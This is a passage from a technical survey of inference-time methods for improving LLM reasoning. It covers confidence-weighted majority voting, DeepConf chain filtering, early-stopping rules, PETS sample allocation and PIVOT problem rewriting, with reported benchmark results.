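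With good weights, a vote could need far fewer samples. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, consider a question with two possible answers that a model gets right 60% of the time. An ordinary vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. If every correct answer counted double, five samples would be enough, because two correct votes would beat three wrong ones.

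### Confidence within a single question

Confidence weights can change the result of a vote only if they differ between answers to the same question, and good calibration does not ensure that. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and its confidence matches those figures. Its ECE is zero, and with equal numbers of easy and hard questions its AUROC is 0.95. But every answer to a given question has the same weight, so the weighted vote gives the same result as the ordinary one.

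Taubenfeld and colleagues measure within-question discrimination. Across all pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, this is how often the right answer has the higher confidence. Random confidence scores would give 50%. Questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong contribute no pairs.

They sampled 30 answers per question from nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on GSM8K, MATH and two broader reasoning tests. They measured confidence in four ways: the length-corrected probability of the whole response, the model's own rating of 0 or 1, its own rating from 0 to 100, and P(True), here the probability that the model writes 1 when asked for a 0 or 1. The last three need a follow-up prompt of about 20 tokens, which adds little to a reasoning chain of several hundred.

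Before the vote, they rescale the confidences c within each question:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{c_j/T}}$$

T is separate from the sampling temperature and controls how much confidence matters. A very large T gives the ordinary vote, and a T near zero gives the answer of the single most confident chain. In the cyclist example, 25 loses with 49% of the total weight when T is 1, but wins with 59% when T is 0.5. Taubenfeld and colleagues used a tenth of the questions to choose T for each model and signal, so the method needs some answers marked right or wrong.

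"Samples saved" in the table compares a weighted vote over ten samples with an ordinary vote of the same accuracy. The ECE figures use confidences corrected with a fitted temperature.

| Confidence signal | ECE | Within-question discrimination | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated 0–100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
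| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated signal saved the fewest samples. Ranking the four signals by how well they separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question gave the same order as ranking them by samples saved. Four signals are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the reasoning above.

Weighting ten samples by P(True) gave the same accuracy as an ordinary vote over 18.6 samples. When both methods used ten samples, weighting raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms, for example from 80% to about 81%. An ordinary vote needs 8.6 more samples to match this small gain because its later samples add little accuracy.

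Much of the gain came from questions where the vote was close. When Taubenfeld and colleagues used P(True) only to break ties, accuracy at ten samples still rose by 0.7%. Choosing the answer with the highest confidence and ignoring the vote counts lowered accuracy by 4.5%. P(True) identifies the right answer in a pair 62% of the time, so it is useful for adjusting a vote but too weak to replace it.

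Scaling the confidence scores also matters. Without it, P(True) saved 32% of samples instead of 46%. With T left at 1, stated confidence on the 0–100 scale made the vote worse than an ordinary one, because at that setting a five-point increase in confidence multiplies a chain's weight by about 148. Training can also improve the weights, as it did for Damani and colleagues' calibrated model.

To find out what the model's confidence reflected, two doctoral students read 90 responses without knowing the confidence or the correct answers. They found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the responses with low confidence relative to others on the same question, and in 33% of those with high confidence. The clearest differences were in how often responses reached a result missing from the answer options (38% against 13%) or left a calculation unfinished (22% against 2%). These flaws vary between responses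 to the same question, as a useful voting weight must.

### Filtering and stopping weak chains

P(True) assesses a finished chain. DeepConf, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, uses token probabilities from the chain itself, so it can also abandon a chain partway through. For each token, it takes the k most probable candidates and averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities:

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P_t(j)$$

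The score is high when one candidate dominates, because the others then have tiny probabilities. It is about 3.5 for two candidates at 99% and 0.1%, and 0.7 for two at 50% each.

Averaging confidence over a whole chain can hide a short stretch of low confidence, so DeepConf averages over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores the chain by its lowest window average. Another version uses only the last 2,048 tokens. Fu and colleagues observed that confidence drops sharply where a chain repeats phrases such as "wait" and "think again", and that errors often follow.

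In votes over 512 chains, the ordinary vote averaged 83.0% across 23 combinations of model and test. Weighting every chain by the confidence of its lowest window also gave 83.0%, and weighting by confidence in the last 2,048 tokens gave 83.2%. Discarding all but the highest-scoring tenth of the chains before the vote raised these averages to 84.4% and 84.5%, so the benefit came almost entirely from removing chains. Filtering by confidence in the first tenth of each chain lowered accuracy to 81.9%, probably because a chain's opening mostly restates the problem and plans an approach.

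Filtering can also remove correct answers. On GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the tenth of samples with the highest confidence over their last 2,048 tokens raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 97.0% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one question out of 30, but lowered it on HMMT from 92.9% to 88.9%. Across 20 settings, filtering samples by their lowest-confidence window raised accuracy in 12 and lowered it in eight, with changes ranging from −4.7 to +9.4 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems where the high-confidence samples tend to share a wrong answer. Keeping the top 90% changed accuracy by less than a point either way.

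To save tokens, DeepConf first completes 16 chains for each problem and sets a confidence threshold that only the top tenth of them would pass. It then cuts off any later chain whose confidence over a window of tokens falls below the threshold. It weights the finished chains' votes by confidence and stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the weight or the number of chains reaches 512. The table compares this with an ordinary vote over 512 full chains. DeepSeek-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

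| Ordinary vote → DeepConf | Tokens (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 323 → 49 | 97.1 → 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT | 409 → 97 | 92.8 → 92.0 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 449 → 160 | 69.8 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 200 → 66 | 84.8 → 89.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 277 → 131 | 82.5 → 78.1 |

The largest saving, 85%, depends on comparing DeepConf with a vote that always samples 512 chains. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, cutting off weak chains reduced the total from 200 to 140 million tokens, and ending the vote early reduced it further to 66 million. An ordinary vote could also end early, so more than half of the 134 million tokens saved did not require token confidence. With a limit of 32 chains, ending the vote early saved only 15% of DeepConf's tokens, because DeepConf always runs the first 16 chains to the end.

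Voting over 512 chains is also not always the most accurate baseline. On the same test, an ordinary vote scored 85.3% with 512 chains but 87.8% with its best number of chains. Filtering by the lowest window scored 90.2% with its own best number, so its advantage was 2.4 points, about half of what the comparison at 512 suggests.

### Ending the vote when the leader is safe

An ordinary vote can be stopped early using only the vote counts. Adaptive-Consistency, the method introduced in *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), checks the counts after each new sample and stops when the leading answer is unlikely to be overtaken. The simple rule of Yang and colleagues instead uses one greedy answer to decide whether to vote at all.

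Suppose the leader has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂. Let x be the leader's true share of the samples that go to either of the two, and treat every value of x as equally likely before sampling. The probability that the leader really is the more common answer is then

$$P\!\left(x>\tfrac12\right) = \frac{\int_{1/2}^{1} x^{v_1}(1-x)^{v_2}\,dx}{\int_{0}^{1} x^{v_1}(1-x)^{v_2}\,dx}$$

This probability equals the chance that v₁ + v₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most v₁ heads. After three matching answers, it is the chance of at most three heads in four tosses, which is 15/16, or about 94%. That is below the 95% threshold, so sampling continues. If the fourth answer also matches, the probability rises to 31/32, or about 97%, and sampling stops. If the fourth answer differs, sampling continues until the leader is ahead 6 to 1, or 8 to 2 if the same rival gets a second vote.

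The 97% is the estimated chance that the leading answer is the model's more common one, not the chance that it is true. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, its first four samples will all repeat that answer 66% of the time, and the rule will then stop sampling. Aggarwal and colleagues expect their method to fail wherever an ordinary vote fails. A count of 8 to 2 is 80% agreement, and Ding found about half of GPT-4.1's answers wrong at that level or above.

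Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on 17 reasoning and coding datasets with three older models. On the reasoning tasks, an ordinary vote used 40 samples per question. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rule used an average of 10.0, and accuracy was 76.2%, compared with 76.4% for the ordinary vote. The rule used an average of 21.7 samples with Vicuna-13B, a weaker model whose answers varied more.

The last samples in an ordinary vote add little accuracy, so a stopping rule can easily match a fixed 40-sample vote with fewer samples. Comparing the two at the same average number of samples is more informative, because it tests whether moving samples from settled questions to disputed ones helps. At an average of ten samples per question, the rule was about 3 points more accurate than an ordinary vote on GSM8K. It also did better than stopping at a fixed level of agreement, which treats three votes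 out of four the same as 30 out of 40.

Li and Long tested a simpler rule on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The rule stops sampling when one answer leads by three votes or after nine samples. On GSM8K, it matched the accuracy of 17 votes with 21% of the tokens. The limit of nine explains much of this saving, since nine votes without early stopping would take only about 53% of the tokens.

A developer who tries many such rules on the same marked questions will also tend to overrate the winner. Li and Long tested 25 combinations of prompts, temperatures and voting rules for gpt-4.1-mini. They repeatedly chose the one with the fewest errors on 150 questions and computed a standard 95% upper limit for its error rate. The error rate on the remaining questions exceeded that limit 22.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. They derive another limit that accounts for picking the best of many combinations.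 It held in all 12,000 of their trials but can be loose. In one case the limit was 10.9%, while the error rate on new questions was 3.9%.

### Dividing a budget across questions

A stopping rule applies to one question at a time, so it does not control the total number of samples. *PETS* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed total among the questions, aiming to raise the chance that each question's vote matches the result that unlimited votes would give.

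If all the questions are available at once, PETS keeps an estimate of how each question's answers are distributed and gives the next sample to the question where it could most improve the expected match. If questions arrive one by one, PETS draws four answers to each and uses their pattern, such as 4–0 or 2–1–1, to place the question in a difficulty group. It calculates each group's number of samples from earlier questions.

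The reported savings in samples are up to 75% when all the questions are available at once and up to 55% when they arrive in sequence. Both figures are based on the number of samples needed to match the results of 64 votes on every question, whether or not those results are correct. For Qwen3-4B on GPQA Diamond, PETS needed 2,780 samples to match them all, or about 14 per question, while an equal split needed 11,013. This criterion favours PETS because an equal split must give every question as many samples as the question with the closest vote needs.

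The differences in accuracy were small. With the same 2,780 chains, PETS scored 69.7% and an equal split scored 68.9%. Across the five models on GPQA Diamond, the difference ranged from −0.2 to +1.0 points. On AIME 2025 it reached 2.6 points, which is less than one question is worth.

Matching the majority vote from unlimited samples helps only where that vote is right. Li and Long derive an ideal allocation that gives the extra samples to questions with a small positive vote margin and none to questions with a negative margin. But vote counts alone can't show whether a close question's margin is positive or negative, so a method such as PETS will give extra samples to both kinds of close question.

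Finding out which questions are close also uses samples. Li and Long tested a practical version of their allocation that draws three answers to each question before dividing the rest of the budget. With a target of nine samples per question, it made 42 errors on 659 GSM8K questions, compared with 44 for an equal split, and used 6% fewer tokens. With a target of five, the first three samples took most of the budget, and its error rate was 8.0%, compared with 7.0% for the equal split.

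### Rewriting the question when answers disagree

If a model's answers are scattered, sampling more may never produce a clear or correct winner. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces PIVOT, a method that rewrites the problem in such cases. PIVOT first samples two answers and returns their shared answer if they match. If they differ, it samples two more and applies the same test to the new pair. If those also differ, the model rewrites the problem in simpler words, keeping its quantities and conditions, and solves the new version once. PIVOT runs the model at most six times per problem.

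To test the switch, Lin and colleagues sorted problems by when a pair first matched, then used Qwen3-8B to compare an ordinary vote over six new answers with one rewrite and one solution. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad-level problems.

| | Share of problems | Vote of six | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, first pair matched | 66.4% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| MATH-500, second pair matched | 10.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% |
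| MATH-500, neither matched | 23.6% | 39.7% | 68.3% |
| OlympiadBench, first pair matched | 55.3% | 65.4% | 61.1% |
| OlympiadBench, second pair matched | 8.7% | 44.8% | 38.1% |
| OlympiadBench, neither matched | 36.0% | 4.1% | 27.8% |

Rewriting did worse than voting where a pair had matched and much better where neither pair had. The direction is the same on both tests, but the sizes of the differences are less certain, because the shares and accuracies together imply that the vote scored about 80% on MATH-500, while the main results give 87.6%. When the same number of problems were chosen for rewriting at random, average accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.6%, which is better evidence for the switch.

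Qwen3-8B averaged 61.3% on seven mathematics tests with a single answer, 68.9% with a vote of six and 75.8% with PIVOT. On the tests where the researchers measured token use, PIVOT used about half as many tokens as the vote. Each run was limited to 8,000 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. With a limit of 16,000, a single answer scored 76.2%, slightly more than PIVOT at 8,000. Some of the disagreement at the lower limit may therefore have come from chains that reached the limit before finishing, and simpler wording may have helped the model to finish.

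PIVOT's lead over the vote shrank at the higher limit, from 6.9 points to 4.2 for Qwen3-8B and from 5.2 to 2.0 for Qwen3-4B. About four-fifths of the 4.2-point lead came from the two AIME tests, where PIVOT led by seven questions out of 60.

Rewriting a problem can remove a necessary condition and turn a correct answer into a wrong one, especially when the new version is too short. PIVOT also never rewrites a problem when the first two answers are wrong in the same way. On OlympiadBench, even a vote among six answers was wrong on about a third of the problems where the first two answers matched.
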